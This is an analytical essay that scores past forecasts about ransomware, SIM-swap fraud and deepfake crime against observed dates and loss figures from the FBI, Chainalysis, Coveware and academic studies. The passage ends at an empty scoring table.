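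These counts measured how many computers encountered the malware, so they could not show that the affiliate business was moving to richer victims. If a gang stops infecting thousands of home computers and breaks into one hospital group instead, the counts fall steeply even if the gang earns more. GandCrab, a new affiliate service, started in January 2018. Its operators announced their retirement in mid-2019 and claimed that the scheme had brought in $2 billion, which nobody has been able to confirm. REvil, which researchers linked to the same people, appeared in April 2019 and went after large companies. Liska's short argument about profit was a better guide to these events than the infection counts.

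Beek's second forecast is easier to score. He expected ransom payments to shift from Bitcoin to currencies that are harder to trace, such as Monero. His reasoning was sound, since investigators can trace Bitcoin, but criminals still took most ransoms in Bitcoin eight years later, according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) from Chainalysis. One likely reason is that criminals have to accept a currency their victims can get, and victims can buy Bitcoin quickly and in large amounts.

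### Stolen files as leverage

Young and Yung had pointed out that a victim with a good backup need not pay. Companies slowly improved their backups, and in November 2019 the Maze gang responded by publishing files it had stolen from Allied Universal, an American security company that had missed a ransom deadline. Within a few months several other gangs, including REvil, had websites for leaking stolen files, and by 2020 the practice was routine.

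Young and Yung described parts of this idea much earlier. In their "information extortion attack", the virus locks one set of files and the attacker demands a different file as the ransom. A checksum, a short code calculated from the desired file, lets the attacker detect a fake. But the victim still complies to recover the locked files, and the attacker doesn't threaten to publish anything.

McAfee's list for 2013 included a question that came closer to the later method: "What if the ransom demand included threats to distribute recorded calls and pictures" from a phone? McAfee expected much more activity in this area during 2013. This was at most a loose forecast of what Maze did to companies, and if it counts as one, it came seven years before the practice was routine.

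Trend Micro, another security vendor, made a clearer prediction in December 2017. It expected that in 2018 criminals would threaten companies over personal data protected by the EU's new privacy law, and demand a ransom smaller than the fine a leak might bring. Criminals did adopt this kind of extortion, but about two years later than predicted. Trend Micro had reasoned from what a leak would cost the victim, while most other forecasters reasoned from what the malware could do.

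Some gangs have since stopped locking files. In *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), Coveware, a company that helps victims deal with extortionists, describes leaked chats from a gang that had largely given up encryption. The gang preferred to trick employees and copy files from online services, which takes less work. The chats also exposed several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret.

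Coveware also made a forecast in an open letter to senior partners at law firms. It expects the campaign against law firms to affect most of the 100 largest in America by the time it "winds down". Unlike many warnings, the forecast includes a quantity, but it gives no date. It will also be harder to check because firms that pay attackers to keep quiet will try to avoid being counted.

### Ransom payments up to 2026

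The ransomware business grew after the forecasts of its decline, according to Chainalysis's figures. The company traced about $220 million in ransoms for 2019 and more than $900 million for 2020. Payments fell in 2022, then reached a record of about $1.25 billion in 2023. They dropped to $892 million in 2024 and, by an initial count, to $820 million in 2025.

According to The Record, gangs claimed 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024, but only 28% of victims paid, the lowest share on record. The median payment more than quadrupled to nearly $60,000.

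In 2014, Europol predicted that fewer victims, at least among private individuals, would pay as they learned that criminals didn't always return the files. The share of victims who paid did eventually fall, but the total paid was far higher in 2025 than in 2014.

There is no yearly total for 2026 yet, but gangs claimed to have carried out 4,641 attacks between January and June, up 6% from 4,381 a year earlier, according to figures from the security company Bitdefender reported in inside-it.ch's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026). In the third quarter, nearly 80% of Coveware's cases ended without a payment. Among clients who did pay, the median payment was $400,000, up 167% from the previous quarter, while the average fell by 45% to about $1 million. Such large changes in three months suggest that a few cases can change the figures substantially. Coveware's median is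 also much higher than Chainalysis's, probably because organisations that hire a professional negotiator tend to be larger.

### The scores

The observed date for ransomware-as-a-service depends on the definition. If screen-locking malware counts, McAfee's forecast about kits was a year late, because Reveton had affiliates in 2012. For file-locking malware only, a service called Tox existed in 2015, and there is strong evidence of regular use by many affiliates from 2016. The table uses 2016, which makes the forecast three years early.

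The date of large-scale loss is less certain. McAfee Labs cited an estimate by an alliance of security vendors that one ransomware family, CryptoWall, had brought in more than $325 million by 2015. If that is right, ransomware had passed $50 million a year by then. Chainalysis's tracing puts the date no later than 2019. None of these forecasters predicted a sum, so the uncertainty does not affect their scores.

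The dated forecasts of growth gave dates that were zero to three years too early. The forecasts that ransomware would fade, or that criminals would abandon Bitcoin, were much less accurate and have still not come true. "At least" marks errors that could still grow.

| Forecast | Milestone | Predicted date | Observed date | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Yung, 1996: extortion with public-key encryption | Routine use | None given | 2013 | Cannot be scored |
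| Symantec, November 2012: ransomware that is harder to undo | Routine use | 2013 | 2013 | 0 |
| Symantec, as reported by Firstpost: ransomware leads cybercrime | Among the main threats to EU police | 2013 | 2015 | +2 |
| McAfee, December 2012: ransomware kits take the lead | Routine use of ransomware-as-a-service | 2013 | 2016 | +3 |
| Europol, September 2014: more file-encrypting ransomware | Growth in police cases | None given | 2015 | Cannot be scored |
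| McAfee, November 2016: ransomware subsides | Lasting fall in attacks and payments | 2017 | Not by the end of 2025 | At least +9 |
| McAfee, November 2016: ransoms move away from Bitcoin | Most ransoms in other currencies | 2017 | Not by the end of 2024 | At least +8 |
| Trend Micro, December 2017: extortion over personal data | Routine use | 2018 | 2020 | +2 |
| Kaspersky, June 2018: mining takes ransomware's place | Lasting replacement | 2018 | Not by the end of 2025 | At least +8 |

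## SIM swapping: a warning that came after the crime

Several forecasters expected ransomware to grow before it did, but criminals were already using SIM swapping to empty South African bank accounts in 2007, nine years before two prominent American warnings about it. Those warnings still came about five years before yearly losses in the United States passed $50 million.

### The first cases, in South Africa

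In December 2007 a man in the Western Cape learned from his bank that something was wrong with his account. His phone company had moved his number to a stranger's SIM card, which left his phone without a signal, and he lost more than R100,000. Jordaan and von Solms's *A Biometrics-based Solution to Combat SIM Swap Fraud* quotes a press report that called this "a new type of fraud" and mentioned an earlier theft of R90,000 from a Cape Town charity. The paper also cites a police estimate that SIM swapping had cost South Africans more than R80 million (roughly $10 million at the time) since February 2007, which would mean about 800 victims if each lost R100,000.

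*Nashua Mobile (Pty) Ltd v GC Pale CC t/a Invasive Plant Solutions* (Ngalwana, 2010), a court judgment, describes one case more fully. In January 2008, a man asked a phone shop in Durban for a SIM card with the number of a secretary who worked far away in George, and the shop gave it to him. That evening the secretary noticed that she couldn't make calls but wasn't concerned. Meanwhile, somebody moved about R160,000 out of her employer's account.

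The employer sued the phone company and lost on appeal. Ngalwana reasoned that a SIM card alone could not open the account, since the thief also needed a profile number, a PIN and a password, and nobody had shown how he got them. This was a reasonable point about cause, but it meant the phone company did not have to pay for the loss even though it had handed over the number.

Banks and phone companies were still blaming each other several years later. TechCentral reported that the banks' crime information centre counted fewer than 100 SIM swaps in 2011 and more than a thousand in 2012. The 2011 count is hard to reconcile with the police estimate. Either the fraud had died down and come back, or the police and the banks were counting different things.

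Early cases also appeared outside South Africa. *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) cites a news report of SIM fraud in Mumbai from 2008 and a British police alert from 2014. Anyone trying to predict SIM swapping in the United States therefore had years of foreign cases to learn from.

### Why thieves wanted phone numbers

Banks created the demand for SIM swapping by improving their security. According to Jordaan and von Solms, a typical South African bank asked online customers for an account number, a PIN and a password. To pay somebody new, the customer also had to enter a code that the bank sent by text message.

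A thief could get the first three items by phishing. The code was harder to get because it expired when the customer logged out and went only to the customer's phone. SIM swapping moved the customer's number to the thief's phone. He could then log in, add a new payee and approve the payment with the code, but he had to finish before the victim realised why their phone was dead.

Later, many companies began to let customers reset a forgotten password by text message. *Criminals Increasing SIM Swap Schemes to Steal Millions of Dollars*, an FBI notice from February 2022, describes thieves who exploit these resets. The thief no longer needs to phish first if the website allows them.

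Cryptocurrency accounts were especially attractive to thieves because no bank can reverse a payment. In the Durban case, the bank recovered about 15% of the money, but a victim whose coins have gone to a thief's own wallet usually has nobody to ask for help recovering them.

### The warnings of 2016

Lorrie Cranor was chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, when somebody took over her phone numbers. Cranor (2016), in *Your mobile phone account could be hijacked by an identity thief*, wrote that a woman with a fake identity card had got two new iPhones from a shop in Ohio and charged them to Cranor's account. The thief doesn't seem to have used the phones, and Cranor thought she meant to sell them.

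Cranor also warned about thieves who want the number itself. Her contacts at a company that provides login checks for mobile banking told her that SIM swapping was already common in Europe and was increasing in the United States. She argued that the problem would matter more as banks and other services sent more codes by text, so phone companies had to check customers' identities more carefully. Her reasoning was good, and a forecaster could have reached roughly the same conclusion from the South African cases, but she gave no date or estimate of losses.

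Cranor's statistics were less useful than her reasoning because they didn't show how many thieves wanted login codes. Reports to the FTC of hijacked or fraudulently opened phone accounts rose from 1,038 in January 2013 to 2,658 in January 2016, but these included cases in which thieves stole handsets to resell, as in Cranor's own case, or opened new accounts in a victim's name.

The second warning was in Grassi's *Digital Authentication Guideline* (2016), draft security rules for federal agencies that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published for comment in May 2016. In July, Fortune (2016) reported that NIST would still accept text-message codes for now, but that they "will no longer be allowed in future releases of this guidance."

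In a post explaining the draft, NIST wrote that it worried most about attacks that criminals could carry out remotely and on a large scale. Researchers had shown that intercepting or redirecting text messages in bulk was getting cheaper and easier. The post doesn't mention SIM swapping, in which a thief has to fool or bribe a phone company for each victim. However, Lee and colleagues note that NIST's guidance listed a "SIM change" among the risks. NIST also stressed that a password with a text code was much safer than a password alone.

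A year later, NIST softened its position and classed text codes as "restricted", which let agencies use them if they recognised the risks. A bank that read the 2016 draft as a forecast of an imminent ban would have been wrong, though the advice to find something safer was sound.

Vendors' annual lists for 2014 to 2018 came too late to predict the first SIM swaps, but they could have predicted the heavy American losses that began in 2021. A vendor that forecast such losses for 2018 would have been three years early. Schatz's categories include fewer warnings about mobile phones for 2016, but they are too broad to show whether any vendor meant SIM swapping. McAfee's earlier warnings about phones concerned ransomware.

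### How well phone companies checked their callers

In 2019 Lee and colleagues at Princeton University tested how hard it was to take over an American phone number. They invented ten customers and opened a prepaid account for each at five companies, 50 accounts in all. After at least a week of ordinary calls and texts on each account, research assistants phoned customer service, said their SIM card seemed faulty and asked to move the number to a new one.

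The assistants played a fairly weak attacker who knew only the victim's name and phone number. They followed a script and used no special persuasion. When they couldn't answer a security question, they said they had forgotten the answer or gave a wrong one. The attacker could also do a few things that any outsider could, such as making a payment on the victim's account or tricking the victim into calling a particular number.

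The assistants got the number moved in 39 of 50 attempts. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon each moved it on all ten attempts, Tracfone on six and US Mobile on three. One correct answer was generally enough, no matter how many the caller had already got wrong. In 21 cases the assistants got through by naming recently dialled numbers, and in nine by giving details of the last payment. In the other nine, staff at Tracfone and US Mobile moved the number without a single correct answer.

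The team also examined 145 websites that used codes sent by text or phone call. On 17 of them, a thief with the victim's number could take over an account without knowing the password. Lee and colleagues told all 17 companies about the flaw, and nine left it in place.

This is strong evidence that SIM swapping was feasible, but the success rate of four in five comes from 50 prepaid accounts at five companies, and prepaid accounts made up only about 21% of American mobile connections. The team also tried one ordinary monthly contract at each of three companies and found hints of stricter checks, but three accounts are too few to settle it. In 2021 the acting chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, overstated the result by saying the study had found that four out of five SIM swap attempts in the United States succeed.

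The study also shows that an attack's feasibility is a poor guide to when criminals will adopt it. In 2019, almost any caller could apparently take over a prepaid number at the three biggest companies, but the FBI was receiving only about a hundred complaints of SIM swapping a year.

### American losses rise and fall

The FBI's complaint centre, IC3, began tracking SIM swapping in 2018, according to The Record. The figures for 2018 to 2021 come from the FBI's notice of February 2022, and the figure for 2022 comes from its *2022 Internet Crime Report*.

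| Period | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 (three years together) | 320 | About $12 million | $38,000 |
| 2021 | 1,611 | Over $68 million | $42,000 |
| 2022 | 2,026 | $72.7 million | $36,000 |
| 2023 | 1,075 | $48.8 million | $45,000 |
| 2024 | 982 | $26.0 million | $26,000 |
| 2025 | 971 | $17.4 million | $18,000 |

Losses first passed $50 million in 2021. The real date could be earlier, because victims and FBI staff may have been slower to recognise SIM swapping before then. The FBI made it a separate crime type only in 2022, so earlier figures may not be fully comparable with later ones.

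Complaints fell by 47% in 2023, while the average loss rose. Over the next two years, complaints fell by only 10%, but total losses fell by 64%. Judging by the complaints, thieves took over nearly as many American numbers in 2025 as in 2023 but got much less from each.

### British figures point the other way

According to the consumer organisation Which?, British members of the fraud-prevention service Cifas, including banks and phone companies, reported 289 unauthorised SIM swaps in 2023 and almost 3,000 in 2024. The percentage in the title of Cifas' *1,055% surge in unauthorised SIM swaps* (2025) is higher than the rise of about 940% that these figures imply. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reports a further rise of 38% in 2025.

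Better reporting probably explains part of this surge. Cifas's director of intelligence said the same of its rising totals in general. Which? found that SIM-swap reports to Action Fraud, where British victims report fraud themselves, had doubled in a year, far less than a tenfold increase. Since IC3 also relies on victims' reports, the doubling is the better comparison with the American figures, which still moved the other way and fell.

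Recent British cases resemble the Princeton experiment. Cavaglieri's *Mobile networks must step up to prevent Sim-swap fraud* describes thieves who contacted the phone company Lebara by online chat and repeatedly failed its security questions. On their third attempt, Lebara still agreed to unlink the customer's email address from her account. The thieves then took over two bank accounts and a PayPal account and spent about £3,500, which the victim later got back.

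### Why American losses fell

SIM swapping was growing quickly when the FBI published its notice in February 2022. A forecast that extended the trend would have been right for 2022 but badly wrong for 2023. The acting chair of the FCC had said in September 2021 that she looked forward to "putting an end to this cyber fraud", but she was stating a goal, not making a forecast.

Stricter FCC rules may have contributed to the smaller losses of 2024 and 2025, though the timing alone isn't enough to establish that. If they did, and if warnings led to the rules, the warnings helped to prevent the losses they described. The FCC started work on the rules in September 2021 and adopted them in November 2023, citing the Princeton research more than 50 times, according to Lee and colleagues. But complaints had already fallen by almost half in 2023, before the rules could have had much effect. Phone companies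 may have tightened their checks without waiting for the FCC. T-Mobile, for instance, told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to identify customers.

Safer ways of logging in could also have reduced the losses. If more Americans used an app or a physical key, criminals could get into fewer accounts with a stolen number, which would fit the falling loss per complaint. Cifas attributes the British rise partly to heavy reliance on codes sent by text, which is consistent with this explanation. Showing that it explains the American fall would require figures on how many American accounts have stopped using text codes, and when.

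The third possibility is that criminals found easier methods. In 2025 the FBI recorded about 4,700 complaints about criminals who took over accounts by posing as a bank's support staff. Losses were $359.7 million, about 20 times those from SIM swapping. A thief who can talk a customer into reading out a code doesn't need to involve the phone company. The FBI also reported that its team for freezing stolen money handled more account takeovers in 2025 than before. This shows that taking over accounts still pays well, but not that former SIM swappers are doing it.

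Some of the fall may be due to a change in how IC3 counts crimes. The 2022 report allowed several crime types per complaint, before IC3 limited each complaint to one, so thefts that began with a SIM swap may have been more likely to count as SIM swapping then.

### The score

Cranor described SIM swapping as a current crime, so the table uses 2016 as her date. Her timing error of −9 means her warning came nine years after the first recorded case. The delay isn't a mistake on her part, because she never said the crime was new. Her warning about losses had no date, so it has no timing error, but an American bank that acted on it at once would have had five years to prepare.

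| Forecast | Milestone | Predicted date | Observed date | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cranor, June 2016: thieves take over numbers to get login codes | First recorded use | 2016, as a current crime | 2007 | −9 |
| Cranor, June 2016: customers are at risk of major financial loss | Large-scale loss | None given | 2021 | Cannot be scored |
| NIST, 2016: future guidance will not allow codes sent by text | Ban in NIST's guidance | None given | Not in the 2017 revision | Cannot be scored |

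## Deepfakes: predicted and observed dates

Most forecasts about deepfakes came early, unlike prominent American warnings about SIM swapping, which came years after the crime began. Between 2018 and 2020, when few cases were known, researchers, analysts and security companies predicted that deepfakes would be used for election scandals, fraud against businesses and blackmail. Criminals did adopt deepfakes for fraud, but the heavy losses probably came several years after 2020, the date in the only one of these forecasts that included a figure for losses. Most forecasters also paid little attention to sexual images made without consent, by far the most common deepfakes at the time.

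### The bet on the 2018 elections

Early fears about deepfakes were mostly political. In 2018 a group of experts bet on whether a deepfake video would cause a scandal during that year's US midterm elections. According to ISPR's *Presence and deepfake video*, even those who bet against such a scandal expected one eventually. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert then at Dartmouth College, expected Americans to start seeing deepfakes in the midterms and in the 2020 election, beSpacific reported.

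The scandal didn't happen in 2018. As the title of InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* suggests, the technology had no visible effect on the result. The article discusses a misleading clip of the reporter Jim Acosta, but it was made without AI, by speeding up part of a real video. The experts who bet against a scandal were right. Farid's forecast is harder to judge. He expected only that deepfakes would appear, so even one that hardly anybody watched would have fulfilled it.

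Suspicions about deepfakes played a part in political scandals in Malaysia and Gabon in 2019, according to *Deepfakes Go Mainstream*, a review of that year by the education company DeepLearning.AI. These suspicions don't prove that anyone used a deepfake, so the scandals don't show that the people who bet on a political deepfake scandal in 2018 were wrong only about the country and the year.

Hwang (2020), in *Deepfakes*, a paper for NATO's centre for strategic communications, suggested that the delay arose because propagandists had easier methods. A good deepfake required many recordings of the target, skilled staff and processors that cost several thousand dollars each. A propagandist could get much the same effect by slowing down a real video so that a politician seemed drunk, or by putting a false caption on an old photograph. People in the field call these alternatives "cheapfakes".

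Hwang himself expected simple deepfakes to become less of a threat as they became more common, because detection software would have more examples to learn from. He was more worried about well-funded campaigns that could build their own models and save a fake for a crucial moment. He gave no dates, and he was writing about propaganda, not fraud.

### Forrester's quarter of a billion dollars

In October 2019 Forrester predicted that deepfakes would cost businesses more than $250 million in 2020, according to Nextgov's *2020 is the Year Data Gets Weaponized* (2019). Forrester's *Singapore Predictions 2020* stated that the figure was global. The forecast was unusually checkable because it named a technology, a kind of victim, a sum and a year.

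The evidence for the $250 million forecast was much weaker. Forrester's *Predictions 2020* cited a theft of $243,000 from an energy company earlier in 2019 and predicted that more would follow because criminals had seen it pay. Criminals would have had to repeat that theft more than 1,000 times in a year to cost businesses $250 million. One successful fraud is good evidence that a method works, but it provides almost no evidence of how many gangs will copy it.

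Forrester later gave this forecast a D for being too early, called it a "moonshot" and conceded that the sum was hard to confirm. In 2020 it had seen more cheapfakes than deepfakes, along with some scams in which criminals left fake voicemails asking for money.

Other writers had already repeated the number, including Stone (2019), who cited it in an article for IBM alongside a prediction by the security writer Bruce Schneier. Schneier expected criminals to add fake video to fake audio and to automate the fraud to commit it on a larger scale. He was right about video but gave no date.

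The security company Forcepoint predicted that in 2020 ransomware gangs would send their targets realistic fake videos of themselves in compromising situations and demand money to keep them private. There is still little sign of this. Of the 3,611 ransomware complaints that the FBI's IC3 received in 2025, only 16 mentioned AI, and these reported no losses, though victims of such blackmail might not want to tell the FBI. Ransomware gangs also had little need for fake videos, since by 2020 they were routinely threatening to publish real files.

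### The workshop at University College London

The best-known academic ranking of AI crimes came from a two-day workshop that University College London (UCL) held in February 2019. The 31 participants were 14 academics, 10 people from the police, defence and other parts of government, and 7 from companies. Most were based in Britain. They considered crimes that might become possible over the next 15 years, until about 2034, and could include acts that were still legal.

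Participants worked in groups of four to six and judged each crime on four criteria:

- **Harm** to victims or to society.
- **Criminal profit**, meaning money or any other aim, such as spreading terror.
- **Achievability**, or how feasible the crime would be with the technology and data available.
- **Defeatability**, or how hard it would be to prevent the crime, detect it or make it unprofitable. Despite the name, a high score meant the crime was difficult to defeat.

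For each criterion, a group wrote the crimes on sticky notes and arranged them on a board with 16 squares in seven columns. The columns had room for one, two, three, four, three, two and one notes, so a group could put only one crime at each extreme. The organisers scored the columns from −3 to +3, averaged the scores across groups and put the four criteria on a common scale. They then calculated an overall score for each crime:

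Overall score = min(achievability + defeatability, harm + profit)

The "min" means only the smaller of the two sums counts. Suppose a crime scores 0.5 for achievability and 0.3 for defeatability, which sum to 0.8, and 1.5 for harm and 1.2 for profit, which sum to 2.7. Its overall score is 0.8. A very harmful crime therefore could not top the list if the participants thought it would be hard to carry out and easy to stop.

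Audio and video impersonation ranked highest overall and scored highly on all four criteria. The participants imagined criminals posing as someone's child in a video call to an elderly parent, talking their way into secure systems by phone, and faking videos of public figures.

Published accounts disagree about how many crimes the participants ranked. UCL's *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020) and Greatrix's *AI enabled future crime* both give 20. The summary of the organisers' journal article gives 18, but the article itself describes 20 (six of high concern, eight of medium and six of low), so 20 is the better number. The organisers merged some similar crimes before ranking them, which may explain the lower count.

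The ranking has no dates, so its timing error can't be measured. It is also purely relative, so one crime had to come first even if the participants thought none of them would cause much trouble. The criteria covered whether a crime would work and be profitable, but not whether it would be more profitable than what criminals were already doing.

The participants also tended to rate crimes against single victims lower than crimes that could affect many people at once. For this reason, they placed AI-assisted stalking in the group of lowest concern. Sexual deepfakes, which usually target one person at a time, would probably have received low ratings too.

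### Bateman's ten scenarios

*Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* (Bateman, 2020) compared deepfakes with the tools criminals already had. Bateman wrote the study, published in July 2020, for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. He examined ten kinds of financial harm, from identity theft to false rumours about banks. For each, he described the existing method, imagined a version with AI-made media and assessed whether the new version would be worth the effort.

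He had little data to work with. In February 2020 Carnegie brought together more than 30 experts from finance, technology and government, and they disagreed sharply. Some ranked deepfakes among the most serious technological problems facing finance, while others thought the danger was overblown. Bateman judged the threat at the time to be low and made several predictions about how it might develop:

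- Criminals could use deepfakes in live video calls to get companies to send money. Poor picture quality would help to hide any flaws.
- Scammers could clone the voice of a victim's relative, but this would take a lot of work and remain less common than indiscriminate scams.
- A major shift to deepfakes in online extortion was unlikely, because blackmailers already made money by bluffing.
- Deepfakes did not seriously threaten the stability of the financial system in healthy economies.

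Bateman also distinguished between fakes meant for the public and fakes that a criminal sends privately to one person. A social media company can check public posts, but phone calls and private messages get much less scrutiny. He thought policymakers had neglected the private kind. Hwang's argument about detection is weaker for private fakes, because better software can't catch a fake call if nobody runs it on the call.

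Like the UCL ranking, Bateman's predictions have no dates, but they are more useful to a bank because they explain which criminals would and would not benefit from deepfakes.

### When criminals started using deepfakes

Deepfakes were already harming people before any of these forecasts. In 2017, according to Hwang, a community on Reddit began sharing pornographic videos with other people's faces swapped in. A program called FakeApp soon let people without technical skills make them too. *Deepfakes Go Mainstream* cites a 2019 finding by Deeptrace, a company that sold detection software, that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornography made without consent, mostly with the faces of female celebrities. Deeptrace could count only videos it could find, so its figure excludes private calls to companies, but it still leaves little doubt that most people were using the technology to make pornography.

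The first recorded criminal use of deepfakes was in 2017 if sexual deepfakes count as a crime. Many places had no specific law against them at the time, so a stricter scorer might use 2019, the date of the first known fraud.

In that case, a British manager got a call from someone who sounded like his German boss and sent $243,000 as the caller asked. The manager recognised his boss's slight accent and the melody of his voice. Bateman writes that the criminals "apparently" cloned the voice, and the company's insurer thought they had probably used commercial software. A talented mimic might have done the same, so even this date isn't completely certain.

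The evidence that criminals routinely used deepfakes in fraud becomes convincing in 2023, although no single piece of it is strong. Fortune (2023) reported that deepfakes of the actor Tom Hanks and the YouTube star MrBeast appeared in false advertisements within a single week that October. The consulting firm Deloitte cites a report that deepfake incidents at financial technology companies rose by 700% during the year. That percentage means little without a starting number, since a rise from 10 cases to 80 would be 700%. Deloitte adds that scam software was on sale on hidden websites for as little as $20.

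In the most famous case, in January 2024, an employee of a company in Hong Kong joined a video call with people who appeared to be her chief financial officer and several colleagues, and sent $25 million on the supposed officer's instructions. Deloitte writes that criminals had created the likenesses with AI. The theft was about 100 times as large as the British one. Bateman had described the basic method three and a half years earlier.

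Public platforms have had trouble with deepfakes too, which counts against Hwang's expectation that common fakes would become easier to root out. TechRadar described a fake livestream of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that promoted a cryptocurrency scam to thousands of viewers. At the time there was no evidence that anybody had lost money, so the audience size doesn't show how much harm the video did.

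Criminals also found a use that neither Bateman's scenarios nor the UCL list included. The FBI describes job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, possibly with deepfakes. Sometimes the applicant's lips don't match the words, or a cough has no matching movement on screen. These applicants usually want to get into the employer's computer network. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns*, by Palmer (2026), mentions North Korean hackers who pose as IT workers in this way.

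### Reported losses in 2025

The $893 million in AI-related losses that victims reported to IC3 for 2025 was about 4% of all reported losses that year. The FBI's breakdown shows that most of this money went to investment fraud:

| Type of crime | AI-related losses, 2025 | Share of all losses from that crime |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
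| Fake technical support | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and distress scams | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Fake jobs and applicants | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Extortion | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| All AI-related complaints | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

The last row also includes crimes not listed here, such as personal data breaches ($18.8 million), and about $95 million that the FBI doesn't assign to any type of crime.

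These figures cover chatbot-written messages as well as deepfakes. Only the figure for distress scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, clearly refers to deepfakes. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to these scams.

Losses from deepfakes alone were therefore between $5 million and $893 million. They would pass the $50 million threshold for large-scale loss if fake voices or videos accounted for only about 8% of the losses from AI-related investment fraud. This seems likely, because the FBI prominently mentions fake celebrities and executives when describing these scams, but it hasn't published a figure that would confirm it.

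The breakdown fits some of the earlier forecasts. The UCL participants rated impersonation lower for profit than for the other criteria because they thought it would be easier to take money from individuals than from institutions. In 2025, business email compromise made up only about 3% of AI-related losses. Bateman's doubts about extortion and cloned relatives also look reasonable so far, since reported losses from both were small. It would be a mistake to rely too much on these totals, though, because the Hong Kong theft alone cost almost as much as all the AI-related business email compromise reported to IC3 in 2025.

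A survey can reach people who never complained to the FBI. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026. Of the 472 whose households had lost money to a scam in 2025, 12% said the costliest one included AI or a deepfake. The margin of error is 5.2 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be between about 7% and 17%.

By comparison, only 2.2% of complaints to IC3 carried the AI label. Part of the gap is probably because Gallup asked every victim about AI, while IC3 depends on what people happen to mention. A direct question helps people remember details but also encourages them to guess. Gallup let victims decide whether the criminals had used AI and acknowledged that this can be hard to tell.

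Gallup also estimated that scams cost American adults about $68 billion in 2025, with a range of $33 billion to $114 billion. The 12% figure can't show how much of this was lost to AI scams, because it is a share of scams rather than of money, and the AI scams could have been much larger or smaller than average. It also includes scams against other members of the household, whom Gallup left out of the $68 billion.

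The most recent figures for businesses come from Pindrop, which sells tools for detecting fake voices. Palmer reports that Pindrop surveyed more than 250 American security leaders and found that 74% had faced a suspected deepfake attack in the past year. A quarter of these reported losses of more than $1 million. That would be about 46 organisations with combined losses of at least $46 million, which is more than all American businesses reported to IC3 for AI-related business email compromise in 2025.

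Many companies may not report such losses, which would explain part of the difference. But Pindrop also counted clean-up costs and staff time, the attacks were only "suspected" deepfakes, and Pindrop benefits if the problem looks large. The survey is a good reason to doubt that IC3's figure is complete, but not to extrapolate $46 million to the whole economy.

### Deloitte's forecast of $40 billion

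In 2024 Deloitte predicted that generative AI could push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027, and gave a growth rate of 32% a year. At that rate, losses would reach only about $37 billion (12.3 × 1.32⁴). Reaching $40 billion would take growth of about 34% a year.

Deloitte gave each of the 26 types of crime that IC3 tracks a score for its exposure to generative AI. It then assumed growth rates for these types under conservative, middling and aggressive scenarios, based on past trends and its own fraud specialists' opinions. The $40 billion forecast covers all fraud losses, including those unrelated to AI. It is easy to misread as a forecast of AI fraud alone, because Deloitte also wrote that generative AI "could cost banks and their customers" that amount.

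The forecast is for 2027, but its growth rate can be checked against earlier years. Growth of 32% a year from $12.3 billion in 2023 implies $16.2 billion for 2024 and $21.4 billion for 2025. IC3 recorded $16.6 billion and $20.9 billion, so the implied figures were about 2% too low for 2024 and about 3% too high for 2025.

This is a good result for a forecast of total losses, but it doesn't show that AI caused the increase. Losses were already rising quickly before most criminals could have used generative AI. IC3 recorded $4.2 billion in 2020, $6.9 billion in 2021, $10.3 billion in 2022 and $12.5 billion in 2023. ChatGPT, which made AI writing widely available, came out only at the end of November 2022. Someone who had never heard of it could have extended the earlier trend in several ways:

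| Method | Forecast for 2025 | Compared with the actual $20.9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte: 32% a year from 2023 | $21.4 billion | 3% too high |
| Same yearly increase in dollars as in 2020–2022 | $19.5 billion | 7% too low |
| Same percentage growth as in 2020–2023 (44% a year) | $25.9 billion | 24% too high |
| Same percentage growth as in 2022–2023 (21% a year) | $18.4 billion | 12% too low |

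Deloitte's forecast came closest, but a straight line from the years before ChatGPT did almost as well. The simple methods' estimates differ by more than $7 billion, so choosing among them after seeing the result could make the old trend look very accurate. The comparison shows that losses of about $21 billion were quite possible without an effect from AI, but it can't rule one out.

Reported AI-related fraud is also too small to explain the rise in total losses, which grew by $8.4 billion between 2023 and 2025. Even if AI caused all $893 million of the losses linked to it, they would account for only about 11% of that growth. The true share could be higher, but nobody has measured it.

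Fraud losses also have other causes. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, 25% more than the year before. The FBI attributes most of this fraud to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficking victims to run the scams. These organisations may well use AI to write messages or fake a face, but they also have a large supply of forced labour and a quick way to receive money from abroad.

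Business email compromise is a more direct test of Deloitte's reasoning, because Deloitte said it might be especially vulnerable to generative AI. In Deloitte's aggressive scenario, losses from email fraud that used generative AI would reach $11.5 billion by 2027. Losses from all business email compromise, with or without AI, rose from about $2.7 billion in 2022 to $3.0 billion in 2025, roughly 4% a year. They would have to almost quadruple in two years to reach Deloitte's figure. Because this was Deloitte's most extreme scenario, a miss wouldn't discredit the whole forecast. But losses from business email compromise have grown much more slowly than the total.

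Losses would now have to grow about 38% a year to reach $40 billion in 2027. They grew 26% in 2025, and two more years at that rate would bring them to about $33 billion.

### The scores

Forrester's forecast implied that deepfake losses would pass $50 million in 2020. They had probably done so by 2025, so by that measure the forecast was up to five years early. But Forrester specified $250 million in losses to businesses, and no public count of deepfake losses had reached that by the end of 2025. This larger error may partly reflect poor records, since the Pindrop survey suggests that the real total could be much higher than the recorded one.

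| Forecast | Milestone | Predicted date | Observed date | Timing error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
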